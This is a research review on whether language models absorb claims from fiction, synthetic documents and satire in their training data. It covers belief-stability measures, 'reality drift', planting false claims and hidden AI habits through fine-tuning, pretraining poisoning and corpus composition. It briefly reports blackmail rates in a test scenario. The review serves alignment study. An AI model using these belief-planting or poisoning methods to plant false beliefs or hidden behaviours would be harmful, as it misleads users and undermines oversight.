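A probability near 1 is therefore a poor guide to how well a belief will last. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose to measure stability directly. For a claim P that the model believes, they take every other claim x that the model does not reject, and calculate:

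γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of all x)

Here t is the lowest probability of any claim the model counts as true. Suppose two models are equally confident of 450°F, and each leaves ten other claims open. If the belief survives nine of those claims in one model and four in the other, its stability is 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The belief would probably have low stability in a model that has never ruled out "most recipes use 350°F".

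The researchers estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models and three subject areas, then challenged the models' beliefs in conversation. Among beliefs held with equal probability, the less stable ones moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 per cent). The study covered ordinary statements about cities, medicines and words, so its results don't yet show how stable a planted claim is. But the measure is well suited to this question because it can distinguish between two models with the same belief rate.

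### Real or fictional

A model trained on a novel could believe the novel's claims, and could also take its people, places and companies to be real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measure the second effect in two ways. They ask the model whether a named entity is real or fictional, as Sutradhar and Roger also did, and they apply a truth probe to statements that the entity exists. They use both measures on real entities such as penicillin, well-known fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and names made up for the test.

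The training documents described an AI model with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. The entities in the test were unrelated to this. The researchers compared a chat model trained directly on the documents with a "grafted" model. To make the grafted model, they trained the add-on using the original pretrained model, then attached it to the chat model. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, with the separations averaged over four habits.

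| Measure | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Real minus made-up entities, from questions | 87.4 points | 31.4 points | 69.7 points |
| Real minus made-up entities, from probes | 30.0 points | 9.7 points | 18.6 points |

Nutter and colleagues call this loss of separation "reality drift". Direct training also caused drift when they planted five false claims instead of habits. In that experiment, grafting avoided 73 per cent of the drift on made-up entities, but it planted the claims somewhat less strongly than direct training did.

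The directly trained model may have become more ready to call anything real without having learned anything about Harry Potter, so it would be rash to conclude that it thinks he exists. Separation between real and invented entities fell under both methods, but in different ways. In its answers to questions, the model became more likely to call invented entities real. In the probe readings, the main change was that real entities fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while invented ones rose only from 45 to 50. A general lean towards affirming that things exist would explain the answers fairly well. If it added 4 to the log-odds of "real" in every case, an entity at 2 per cent would rise to 53, while one at 97 per cent could hardly rise at all.

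The drift on famous fiction is also much larger than the drift Sutradhar and Roger found after ordinary fine-tuning. The models and training documents differ, and no experiment has yet isolated the cause of the gap.

Familiarity does seem to matter. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements from known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, with statements about invented places such as Norminsk. They tested 21 models by putting 100 such statements in the prompt and then asking whether real statements were true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model no longer called a statement true that it had accepted before:

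retraction rate = (accepted truths that the model now rejects) / (all truths it accepted before)

The unfamiliar statements generally caused more retractions than familiar fiction, often more than 50 per cent. The researchers also retrained truth probes with the invented statements counted as true, and found less instability.

One interpretation is that models already represent Bikini Bottom as fictional, so treating it as real changes little else in what they believe. But an answer of "neither" counts as a retraction in the prompt test. After a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk, a model may answer "neither" because the exercise looks like nonsense, without having lost confidence in real geography. The experiment also involved no fine-tuning on the statements. It suggests that labels may be needed most for fiction the model has not seen before, but does not test whether they help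 there.

### Depth after labelled training

Most of these depth tests used models trained on unlabelled documents. The most demanding test that Slocum and colleagues ran on documents with disclaimers was the side-by-side comparison. Plausible claims held up about as well in that test with a disclaimer as without one, which is some evidence that models believe labelled claims as deeply as unlabelled ones. The evidence would be stronger if models trained on labelled documents also passed the tests that a pretending model fails, such as the warning about false training and the situations in which a wrong answer does harm.

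Sutradhar and Roger trained models to accept whatever a tag in the prompt stated, then challenged them over several turns. These models held on to the tagged facts better than a model without this training that had the same facts in its prompt, but gave them up more readily than models fine-tuned on one fact without a tag. The comparison does not isolate the effect of framing, because the models fine-tuned without a tag had trained on many more documents per fact, the tag was present during the challenge, and the tag did not label its contents as false.

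A meaningless tag also reduces reality drift. When Nutter and colleagues put a masked tag in front of every training document, the directly trained model's belief in fictional entities fell from 51.7 to 25.7 per cent, and in made-up ones from 58.8 to 27.7. The trained habits also weakened, by 12.8 points on average. A prefix can evidently limit the general credulity that comes from training on invented material, even if it leaves the content of the documents in place.

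It is also unknown whether Penman's models, which rarely called labelled claims fictional, would have defended those claims. To find out, researchers could train one model on labelled articles and another on the same articles without labels, and stop training each when it reaches the same belief rate on plain questions. They could then warn both models that their training may have included false claims, describe a situation in which using the wrong temperature would be dangerous, and ask whether a baker named in the articles is a real person. If the model trained with labels abandoned the claims sooner, the labels would have had an effect that the belief rate does not detect.

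## Whether fine-tuning results carry over to pretraining

Language models are pretrained on a great deal of fiction, but they do not come to believe that Harry Potter is real. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B assigns a 1 per cent probability to his existence. One might object that if models came to believe training content regardless of its label, this model would believe in Hogwarts, so the fine-tuning experiments must have produced an effect that ordinary training does not.

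The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can learn what a book says separately from learning that the book is fiction. Models have clearly learned what the Harry Potter books say, since they can name the headmaster of Hogwarts even when the question doesn't mention a novel. But they could have learned that Harry Potter is fictional from other documents, and the novel's title page may have contributed nothing. Encyclopedia articles, reviews and interviews call him a fictional character, which trains the answer "fictional" directly, much as explicit corrections did in the experiments of Raza and colleagues.

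The false documents in the disclaimer experiments carried notices but had no such outside commentary. A story about a boy wizard is also an easy case, because magic contradicts most of what a model reads. A better test of the objection would be a little-known novel in which a baker casually sets the oven to 450°F.

Pretraining differs from fine-tuning in other ways too. The false text competes with true text on the same subject, and each story is a tiny part of a huge corpus. Post-training, which later turns the model into an assistant, might also teach it to separate fiction from fact.

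### Training before and after post-training

Nutter and colleagues compared training on synthetic documents before and after post-training. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. They gave another copy the same post-training first and the synthetic documents last. They also included a control model that was not trained on the documents.

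Both trained models gave a probability of 94 to 95 per cent that the documents' invented companies and people were real, compared with 53 per cent for the control, so post-training did not remove the belief. The two models differed on made-up entities that the documents never mentioned. When the documents came before post-training, the probability that these entities were real was only 5 points above the control's. When the documents came last, it was 61 per cent, and the published figures imply a rise of about 30 points. That model's score on grade-school mathematics also fell to 3 per cent, while the other model scored 92 per cent.

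This separates two effects that the Harry Potter objection combines. The first, a general readiness to call invented things real, seems to be largely a side effect of training a finished chat model on synthetic documents, so it is not surprising that ordinary models lack it. The second, absorbing the documents' particular content, occurred whether the model was trained on them before or after chat training.

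The distinction also held when Nutter and colleagues planted five false claims by grafting, in which the add-on is trained on the base model and then attached to the chat model. They compared the grafted model with an early checkpoint of the directly trained chat model, chosen because its belief in the claims was about as strong.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | Real minus made-up entities |
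|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8% | 87.3 points |
| Direct training, early checkpoint | 84.2% | 60.3 points |
| Grafted add-on | 81.8% | 80.5 points |

The grafted model still distinguished real entities from made-up ones almost as well as the original, yet it believed the false claims. A model's correct answer that Harry Potter is fictional is therefore poor evidence that it does not believe plausible details from the novels in its training data.

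None of these documents had a fiction label. Commercial post-training also uses far more than 200,000 examples, which might make a difference. Before any training on the documents, the released Qwen3-14B, which had much more post-training, assigned a 25 per cent probability to their entities being real. That is about half the control's figure, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Post-training can also weaken what a model learned earlier. Nutter and colleagues tested 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models that Cho and colleagues had trained on documents about good values for an AI. Before post-training, these models never blackmailed anyone in a test scenario, while control models did so 19 per cent of the time. After supervised post-training, the rates were 31.5 per cent for these models and 37 per cent for the controls, so most of the difference had disappeared. Factual beliefs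 may be less affected, because post-training targets behaviour directly and few of its examples would mention a fact such as the oven temperature in an obscure novel.

Factual preferences learned in pretraining can survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers added pretraining text that favoured a chosen answer in comparisons between facts or between products. After post-training, the models still tended to favour that answer on questions they had not trained on. Post-training is therefore not a general remedy, but the added text had no label, so the result doesn't show how post-training interacts with one.

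### Spread-out exposure and learning rate

A novel's invented facts make up a much smaller share of pretraining data than a planted claim does of fine-tuning data, so they should affect the model's beliefs less. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used several of the same false claims, including the cake temperature and the Kansas vote. Training on fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated pretraining text, reduced the model's internal bias towards the planted subject and also affected how strongly it believed the claim.

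However, belief does not necessarily grow in proportion to exposure. *Layer of Truth* (2025) mixed false statements into continued pretraining, which resumes the pretraining procedure on new text. The models' answers flipped abruptly between checkpoints, for example from "puck" to "ball". When all the relevant text was false, a shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. Concrete and common facts shifted more than specialised ones. This does not necessarily mean that well-known truths are easier to overturn, because the study measured the change in likelihood, and a fact that starts with a high probability has further to fall.

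The point in training at which the text appears also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserted synthetic documents about AI behaviour throughout pretraining, only in the last 9 per cent, or only in the final 1 per cent. Documents near the end had a larger effect on the base model. After post-training the pattern was less clear. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 13.2 per cent of the time, against 15.2 per cent for those trained on them only at the end. Fine-tuning always puts the false text last, so it may overstate the immediate effect of a novel that appears halfway through pretraining.

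A lower learning rate is a less convincing explanation, because pretraining does not always use lower rates than fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger kept false facts out of a model's untagged answers only at the lowest of three rates, 0.00006, but the from-scratch experiments described below used 0.0003, which is higher than any of the three. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Sutradhar and Roger trained a LoRA add-on and not the whole network. Pretraining differs more clearly in that each update combines a story with a large batch of unrelated documents, so no step is devoted to the story's claims.

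### Random errors and consistent ones

True text might be enough to protect a model if training naturally favoured the truth when documents disagree. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch. The main corpus had 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, and in the other they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

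Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one would give a misleading result. Suppose a mistake can take four equally likely forms, and the model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text. It gives the correct answer 50 per cent and each wrong one 12.5 per cent, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the generator could produce:

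share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure, no matter how many forms the mistake can take. The table shows the share for three kinds of error. The 86-million-parameter models were tested on problems from their training data, and the larger ones on new problems.

| Errors in the training text | 86 million parameters | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
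|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Error chosen by a rule the model can learn | – | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The models modestly preferred the truth to random errors, but showed no preference for it over a consistent false rule. In the third row, a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus contained. The share fell below 50 per cent, which could reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a preference for the false one. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65 per cent of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer the rule selected.

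The preference for truth over random errors is also fragile. On the main corpus it appeared at 86 million parameters but not in smaller models, and on new problems it appeared clearly only in models with at least 418 million. Krestnikov has withdrawn some stronger claims made in the paper's first version. The idea in its title, that models prefer truth because it compresses better, remains unproven. Two experiments designed to show it instead measured how the models spread probability over wrong answers.

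The model did favour the correct answer over one consistent rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer got 55.6 per cent of the probability. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements. The exception matters for fiction because a realistic novel also changes a few facts and leaves most of the world as it is.

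### Why an invented world resembles a consistent error

Fictional worlds are usually consistent. Hogwarts is a school for wizards in the novels, the films and fan fiction. Learning this helps a model predict many later sentences, whereas learning a random mistake in one document doesn't help it predict the next document. Fiction therefore resembles the consistent false rule much more than the random errors, and the training objective alone should do little to make a model filter it out.

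Krestnikov's experiment on Wikipedia comes closest to training on an invented world. In one corpus, Krestnikov replaced every entity in half of the paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, about as often as the altered one.

With real fiction, a false claim and the factual text that contradicts it are seldom equally common. Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the more common version when the errors were consistent. When false solutions made up 60 per cent of the corpus, the model preferred them in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 per cent it preferred them in 90 per cent. By the same logic, thousands of real recipes should outweigh one novel that gives 450°F. This would protect a model from false claims in fiction even without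 a fiction label, but only on subjects that factual text also covers.

Some evidence suggests that links between subjects also help. Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of a consistent false rule against other kinds of problem. In the simpler pairwise comparison, the share of pairs in which the smallest models preferred the correct solution rose from 47 to 71 per cent. At 86 million parameters, it rose from 51 to 60 per cent. A claim about baking has testable consequences, such as burnt cakes, that other documents may describe, but a novelist can adjust those consequences to fit the story.

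The comparison with fiction has an important limit, because Krestnikov deliberately gave true and false solutions the same format and no label. Nothing before the first error showed which kind the model was reading, whereas a novel provides plenty of cues. A model can learn both 350°F and 450°F and use the context to choose between them, even without a general preference for truth. The experiments show only that a model would need such cues, or contrary text elsewhere, to distinguish true claims from fictional ones.

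### Learning to track what kind of document it is

Pretraining may encourage models to use those cues. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that detects an early falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the document better.

In their simplest setting, each training sequence gives an attribute for one subject and then for another. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the number of possible attributes is very large, a model that works out which kind of sequence it is reading lowers its loss on the second attribute by:

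H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain from keeping track of truth is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are true, and zero when they are all true or all false. Pretraining on a varied corpus may therefore reward a model for tracking truth in a way that the fine-tuning experiments did not, because every document on the planted subject in those experiments supported the same false claim. The fine-tuning mixture also contained ordinary web pages, but a model could already tell them from the false documents by their subjects.

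Timing might also matter. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models that memorised individual facts in a few steps, but learned to separate true sequences from false ones only much later. A short fine-tuning run could end after the first phase. But a pretrained model already represents truth to some extent, so fine-tuning need not teach this from scratch, and nobody has shown that longer fine-tuning on labelled documents would bring about the second phase.

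The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2 per cent of the events were marked certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels reflect how an article presents an event, so if an article accurately reports that a strike did not happen, the strike counts as "false". Fiction probably clusters much more strongly, since a novel is fictional throughout, but the researchers did not measure this.

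In this account, the model is rewarded only for predicting the rest of the same document, so training doesn't require it to keep a story's claims out of its other answers.

### An experiment to settle the question

To find out whether labels work differently in pretraining, researchers could write several hundred short fictional worlds, each with a few plausible claims that no other text mentions, and scatter them through a pretraining corpus. They would assign each world at random to one of four treatments:

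| Heading on the stories | Articles elsewhere that describe the stories as fiction |
|---|---|
| Neutral, of equal length | No |
| "This is fiction" | No |
| Neutral, of equal length | Yes |
| "This is fiction" | Yes |

After normal post-training, the researchers would ask the model about the claims as if they were ordinary facts, ask whether the characters were real, and check that the model could still answer questions about the stories. If only the outside articles lowered belief, the Harry Potter objection would have little to do with labels on the books themselves.

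A second model should train only on worlds without outside articles. The first model could learn from the articles what the heading means and might then apply this to worlds without articles, as happened with the random tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the two models would show whether the heading has an effect when no world in the training data has outside articles.

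The researchers would also fine-tune a finished chat model on the same stories. If b is the belief rate, the effect of the heading at each stage is:

E = b(neutral heading) − b("this is fiction")

Fine-tuning results would not carry over to pretraining if the fiction label's effect, E, were large in pretraining but near zero in fine-tuning. For a fair comparison, the pretrained and fine-tuned models should believe the stories about equally when the headings are neutral. Otherwise, belief in one model could be so close to the maximum that it hides the label's effect.

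Nobody seems to have published a pretraining version of this experiment, but several studies cover parts of it. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) trained one BERT model on Wikipedia alone and another on Wikipedia and novels, with 2 billion words for each. The novels improved the model's predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia text. The study did not test whether the model believed anything in the novels.

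| Study | What differed between the models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI & Fictionality* | Training text with or without novels | Use of language |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | When synthetic documents entered pretraining | Behaviour |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents about a labelled mode, or none, before post-training | Behaviour |
| Nutter and colleagues | Synthetic documents before or after post-training | Behaviour, factual belief and credulity |

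O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing labels. After their model learned the quarantine token, they trained it on 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the token, and the token still partly confined the bad advice that came later. An association between a label and a kind of content can therefore survive a lot of unrelated training. This result doesn't show whether the association would also keep an invented fact out of ordinary answers.

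*The SMeL Test* calls pretraining with information about each document's source a promising way to teach models to judge sources, but notes that existing models trained this way are small and lack modern post-training. Grafting would allow a first test on a current model with less compute. Researchers could train two add-ons on the base model, one on labelled stories and the other on the same stories with neutral headings, then attach each to the finished chat model. Nutter and colleagues have shown that false claims planted this way survive the transfer, so the label would be the only new part of the experiment.

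---

This note is for whoever runs the project, not part of the section. I left out the mixed-document result, the earthquake case and the LoRA-size result, all marked "(authors' post)", because the supplied pages don't include them and I found no decision on whether the refusal of the related paper covers its findings.

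## What fiction, fan writing and satire in training corpora do to factual answers

Web crawls and book collections contain stories, fan wikis and jokes, so language models train on a good deal of invented text that nobody added deliberately. A few studies have varied the amount of fiction in a real corpus, or mixed realistic invented events into ordinary web text. They found clear effects on style and smaller ones on test scores. Neither effect shows that a model has taken a story for fact, since a model can also do worse on a knowledge test because novels replaced factual text in its training data.

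### How much fiction the corpora contain

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. The "creative writing" format, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9 per cent of the corpus, or about 3.8 billion tokens.

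Developers usually filter web text for quality before training, and the choice of filter greatly affects the share of fiction in what remains. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score highly for educational value. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
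| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu leaves a corpus with almost twelve times as much encyclopedic text as creative writing, while filtering with DCLM-fasttext leaves only about 1.3 times as much. If factual text on the same subject protects a model from learning a story's claims as fact, two models trained on the same crawl could get different amounts of protection depending on the filter used.

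The creative writing share only roughly measures the amount of fiction, because it includes lyrics and poems and probably misses most fan wikis. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), fandom.com, which hosts such wikis, was among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl in December 2025. A fan wiki may describe a fictional planet's climate and history in the same neutral tone that Wikipedia uses for a real country, so a classifier could easily label it an encyclopedia article. The scheme has no separate format for satirical news, which could end up under news or blogs.

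Fan fiction is also hard to count. *FicSim* (2025), a dataset for comparing long stories, drew on Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site with more than 15 million works. The site restricted crawling in December 2022, including by Common Crawl. Older crawls may still contain its stories, and the restriction does not cover copies on other sites.

Book collections contain a much higher proportion of fiction than the web does. *Generative AI & Fictionality* cites an analysis in *The Atlantic* that found about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on novels alone. Stories also appear in the later stages of training. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of why models write such similar stories, found 78,958 stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public.

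### What remains of the label

Researchers generally have to build a classifier to find the fiction in a corpus, which suggests that the corpus has no usable label. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, researchers used a language model to label sample passages as fiction or nonfiction, then trained a small classifier on those labels. On a test set of published prose, half of it fiction, the classifier found 98 per cent of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it flagged were nonfiction, which implies that it wrongly flagged about a third of the nonfiction. The error rate may be lower on web text, because a product page is easier to tell from a story than literary nonfiction is.

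De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) used the digitised collection of the National Library of Norway in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. The catalogue recorded the original language of most books but the genre of far fewer, so they trained a classifier to separate fiction from nonfiction. The classifier was 98 per cent accurate.

Even if a fiction label remains in a book's text, the model may not have access to it when training on most of the book. Developers cut long documents into sequences, and the model predicts each token only from earlier tokens in the same sequence. Wettig and colleagues and de la Rosa and colleagues both used sequences of 2,048 tokens. At about 1.3 tokens per word, a novel of 100,000 words fills more than 60 such sequences, and the words "a novel" on the title page are in the first one. For the other 98 per cent of the book, only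 the style and content indicate that it is fiction. Longer sequences reduce the problem, but the title page precedes all of the text only if the whole book fits in one sequence.

Short stories are easier to keep labelled as fiction than longer works, because a heading can stay in the same training sequence as the whole text. Many stories on Archive of Our Own also have detailed tags, but these reach the model only if the extraction software keeps the part of the page that contains them.

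### Novels in BERT's training data

*Generative AI & Fictionality* tests two BERT models, one trained with novels and one without, by hiding single words in texts neither had trained on and counting how often each model guessed the hidden word.

| Test text | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

Both models trained on the same amount of text, but the second had 500 million words of novels in place of a quarter of the first model's Wikipedia text. The missing Wikipedia text alone could explain its slightly lower score on Wikipedia. The test also counts every kind of word, so the lower score could mean the model got worse at predicting facts or at imitating an encyclopedia's phrasing.

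The model trained with novels did especially badly on some first names, including "michelle" and "ronnie", which were among the five words on which its performance dropped most. In an encyclopedia article, the right first name is often a fact about a real person. But a novelist can call a character anything, so training on novels may have made the model less certain about names without teaching it any false ones.

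The effect on style was much clearer. About half of the sentences generated by the model trained with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. The Wikipedia model wrote in an encyclopedic style, but not always accurately. One of its sentences described elections to the Lok Sabha in British India in 1902, although the Lok Sabha is the lower house of independent India's parliament. A model trained only on an encyclopedia can invent facts, so an invented place or law in a model's answer is not in itself evidence that the model learned it from fiction.

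### The Norwegian experiment

De la Rosa and colleagues tested much larger models, because the Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion words, then trained copies of it for another 10,000 steps on different collections of copyrighted text. The fiction collection had 117,319 books and the nonfiction collection 359,979. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the nine skills they measured, and the sum of all nine scores.

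| Added text | World knowledge | Fairness and truthfulness | Variation and readability | Sum of nine skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.10 | 53.51 | 59.66 | 413.98 |
| Fiction | 39.74 | 47.99 | 64.33 | 408.20 |
| Nonfiction | 41.06 | 56.51 | 60.14 | 427.40 |
| Newspapers | 41.55 | 48.04 | 60.85 | 440.35 |
| Translated books | 40.97 | 48.21 | 62.15 | 409.54 |

The researchers describe fiction as the only addition that lowered overall performance, by 1.40 per cent. In their detailed scores, however, the model with translated books added also did worse than the original, perhaps because many translated books are novels. Adding fiction produced the highest score for how varied and readable the model's writing was.

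Fiction lowered the combined fairness and truthfulness score by 5.5 points, but newspapers lowered it by almost exactly as much, so invented content cannot be the general explanation for the drop. The score also combines a test of social bias with a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA, so a model could lose points by becoming more prejudiced without becoming less accurate.

The world knowledge score is a better measure of factual answers because it comes from quiz and science questions. Training on fiction lowered it by 1.4 points, while every other collection changed it by less than one point. This is the most direct evidence from a real corpus that training on more fiction can make factual answers worse. But the model may have forgotten some facts during 10,000 steps of training on novels, rather than learned false ones. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to examine the wrong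 answers, which should match the novels' claims if the model absorbed them and be more varied if it forgot facts.

The fiction model also went through its books about 2.3 times as often as the nonfiction model, because each copy trained for the same number of steps and the nonfiction collection had 2.3 times as many words. The original training data already included out-of-copyright books, some of them presumably novels, so the experiment compares models trained on more and less fiction and has no model trained without any.

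Wettig and colleagues looked for the mixture of web text that would best prepare a model for MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture. The predicted mixture contained only 0.4 per cent creative writing, about a fifth of the usual share. It also halved the share of news articles and removed nearly all user reviews, while raising academic writing from 2.7 to 16.8 per cent. Because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, the share of creative writing may have fallen because academic text was more useful for the test, even if the stories taught the models nothing false.

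### Invented events in ordinary web text

When a model is trained on real novels, it is hard to know which of their claims it could have learned elsewhere. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about them as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They avoided science fiction and fantasy so that the documents would resemble ordinary web text. One event involves a "Ring of Silence Protocol", first tested at Lake Ypsilon.

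The researchers continued training several Llama and Gemma base models on batches that were 5 per cent invented documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text. They then asked four-option multiple-choice questions, using only those that GPT-4o could not answer without the relevant document. In one version, they trained on documents about two thirds of the events and held back the rest. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

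| Questions about | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events held back from training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 points on events covered in its training documents and by 12.9 points on events that were not. Assuming the questions are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two gains is about −3 to +4 points. The result is therefore compatible with either no learning of individual facts or a modest amount. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly "distributionally", picking up general patterns in the invented documents that also helped with events the documents did not cover.

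Part of the gain came from a flaw in the questions. Nearly a third of them included the phrase "Western and Eastern" as a wrong option, and the model often chose it before training. It had done so on 93 of the 357 questions about training events that it later answered correctly, and on 54 of the 183 about held-back events.

Without the held-back events, the rise from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent would have looked as if the model had simply learned the invented facts. Researchers studying labelled fiction could use the same control by asking the model about similar invented claims that appear in no training document. If its belief in those claims also rose, that increase would reflect a general change in how the model answers.

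Other measurements do suggest that the models learned some facts. Their predictions of the correct answers improved more when the training documents covered every event than when a third of the events were missing. Models trained on structured outlines of the events, which listed the invented people and places, memorised the outlines almost perfectly, but their answers improved least. Training on documents in several styles worked better. By the same reasoning, a fictional world that appears in novels, wikis, reviews and fan fiction should be easier for a model to learn than one described in a single book, even if that book is repeated many times in the training data.

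Kirchenbauer and colleagues also checked how well the models predicted answers to TriviaQA, a set of questions about real facts. The predictions did not improve, but they followed a similar course when the researchers trained on web text alone, so the invented documents caused no obvious extra damage to knowledge of unrelated real facts. This test could not detect more specific false beliefs, such as that Lake Ypsilon exists.

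The multiple-choice questions could not detect such a belief either, because each one required the model to choose among four answers. A model that treated the Ring of Silence Protocol as fictional could still select Lake Ypsilon, just as a reader can answer a quiz about a novel. Adding the option "no such protocol exists" would make the test more informative. The researchers also ask whether the documents would have any observable effect at the scale of pretraining, if their share fell from 5 per cent to 0.0005 per cent or less, but they did not test this.

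### Myths and fiction in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is one of the few established tests with questions that treat fiction as real. Lin, Hilton and Evans published it in 2021, with 817 questions in 38 categories, including some for fiction, myths and fairy tales. One question is about what happens to someone who runs into the wall between platforms 9 and 10 at King's Cross station, where the Harry Potter novels place a magical entrance. In the original study, the best model answered 58 per cent of all the questions truthfully, while people answered 94 per cent truthfully.

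A question like this strongly suggests the story it comes from. A model that answers with the magical platform may be continuing the story, or assuming that the user wants it to, without holding any false belief about London stations. The answer depends mostly on how the model interprets the question, so the question is a poor test of whether fiction has changed the model's beliefs about the real world. An ordinary question that does not bring the story to mind would show such a change more clearly.

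Scores from current models are also hard to interpret. The questions and their reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. An average over the whole test doesn't show the results for the fiction category separately. An informative test would compare results on the published fiction questions with results on new ones based on less familiar stories, and check whether each wrong answer matched the story.

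### Satire, hoaxes and retractions

Satire is a better test of what happens when a label is lost than most fiction, because satirical articles imitate news. Apart from its content, the main sign that an article in *The Onion* is a joke is the site's name, which disappears when someone copies the text elsewhere. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, included advice from an *Onion* article to eat at least one small rock a day. Google explained that a geological software company had republished the article on its website, and that the summary had linked to that page.

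This error came from a retrieved page, so it is weak evidence of what the underlying model learned in training. Slocum and colleagues found that a false search result could change a model's answers even if the model had not been trained on the false claim. When a system with a search tool repeats a joke or a hoax, researchers can look for the cause by asking the same question with the tool switched off, and by asking an older model whose training data end before the text appeared.

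| With search | Same model without search | Older model without search | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Correct answer | Correct answer | A retrieved page |
| False claim | False claim | Correct answer | Training |
| False claim | False claim | False claim | An earlier source, or a mistake that models make anyway |

Comparing an older model with a newer one works best for claims with an unusual detail, such as a name or a precise figure, because two models could both guess a plausible date but are unlikely to invent the same surname independently. A newer model may give a false answer only because it is more willing to answer, so researchers should also test similar claims that nobody has published.

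Unlike satirists, hoaxers hide the fact that they made the story up. The original page has no fiction label, and any correction comes later, from a journalist or an encyclopedia. A model that learns the hoax but not the correction has therefore not ignored a label.

Retracted papers have the same structure, with the advantage that journals record the date of each retraction. Most of the retracted papers Gracia found in training datasets carried no retraction notice. Gracia's models also gave wrong answers about corrected laws and standards when they were given no documents, so those errors came from training or guessing rather than retrieval.

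The dates make a further comparison possible. Researchers could take two models from the same developer, one with training data that end before a group of papers was retracted and one with data that end afterwards. Let b be the share of answers that accept a paper's main finding. For the retracted papers R and a comparison group C of similar papers that remain in good standing, the effect of the retractions would be:

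D = [b(R, newer model) − b(R, older model)] − [b(C, newer model) − b(C, older model)]

In an invented example, if acceptance falls from 70 to 60 per cent for the retracted papers and from 68 to 66 per cent for the others, D is −8 percentage points. The comparison group controls for general differences between the two models, such as greater caution in the newer one.

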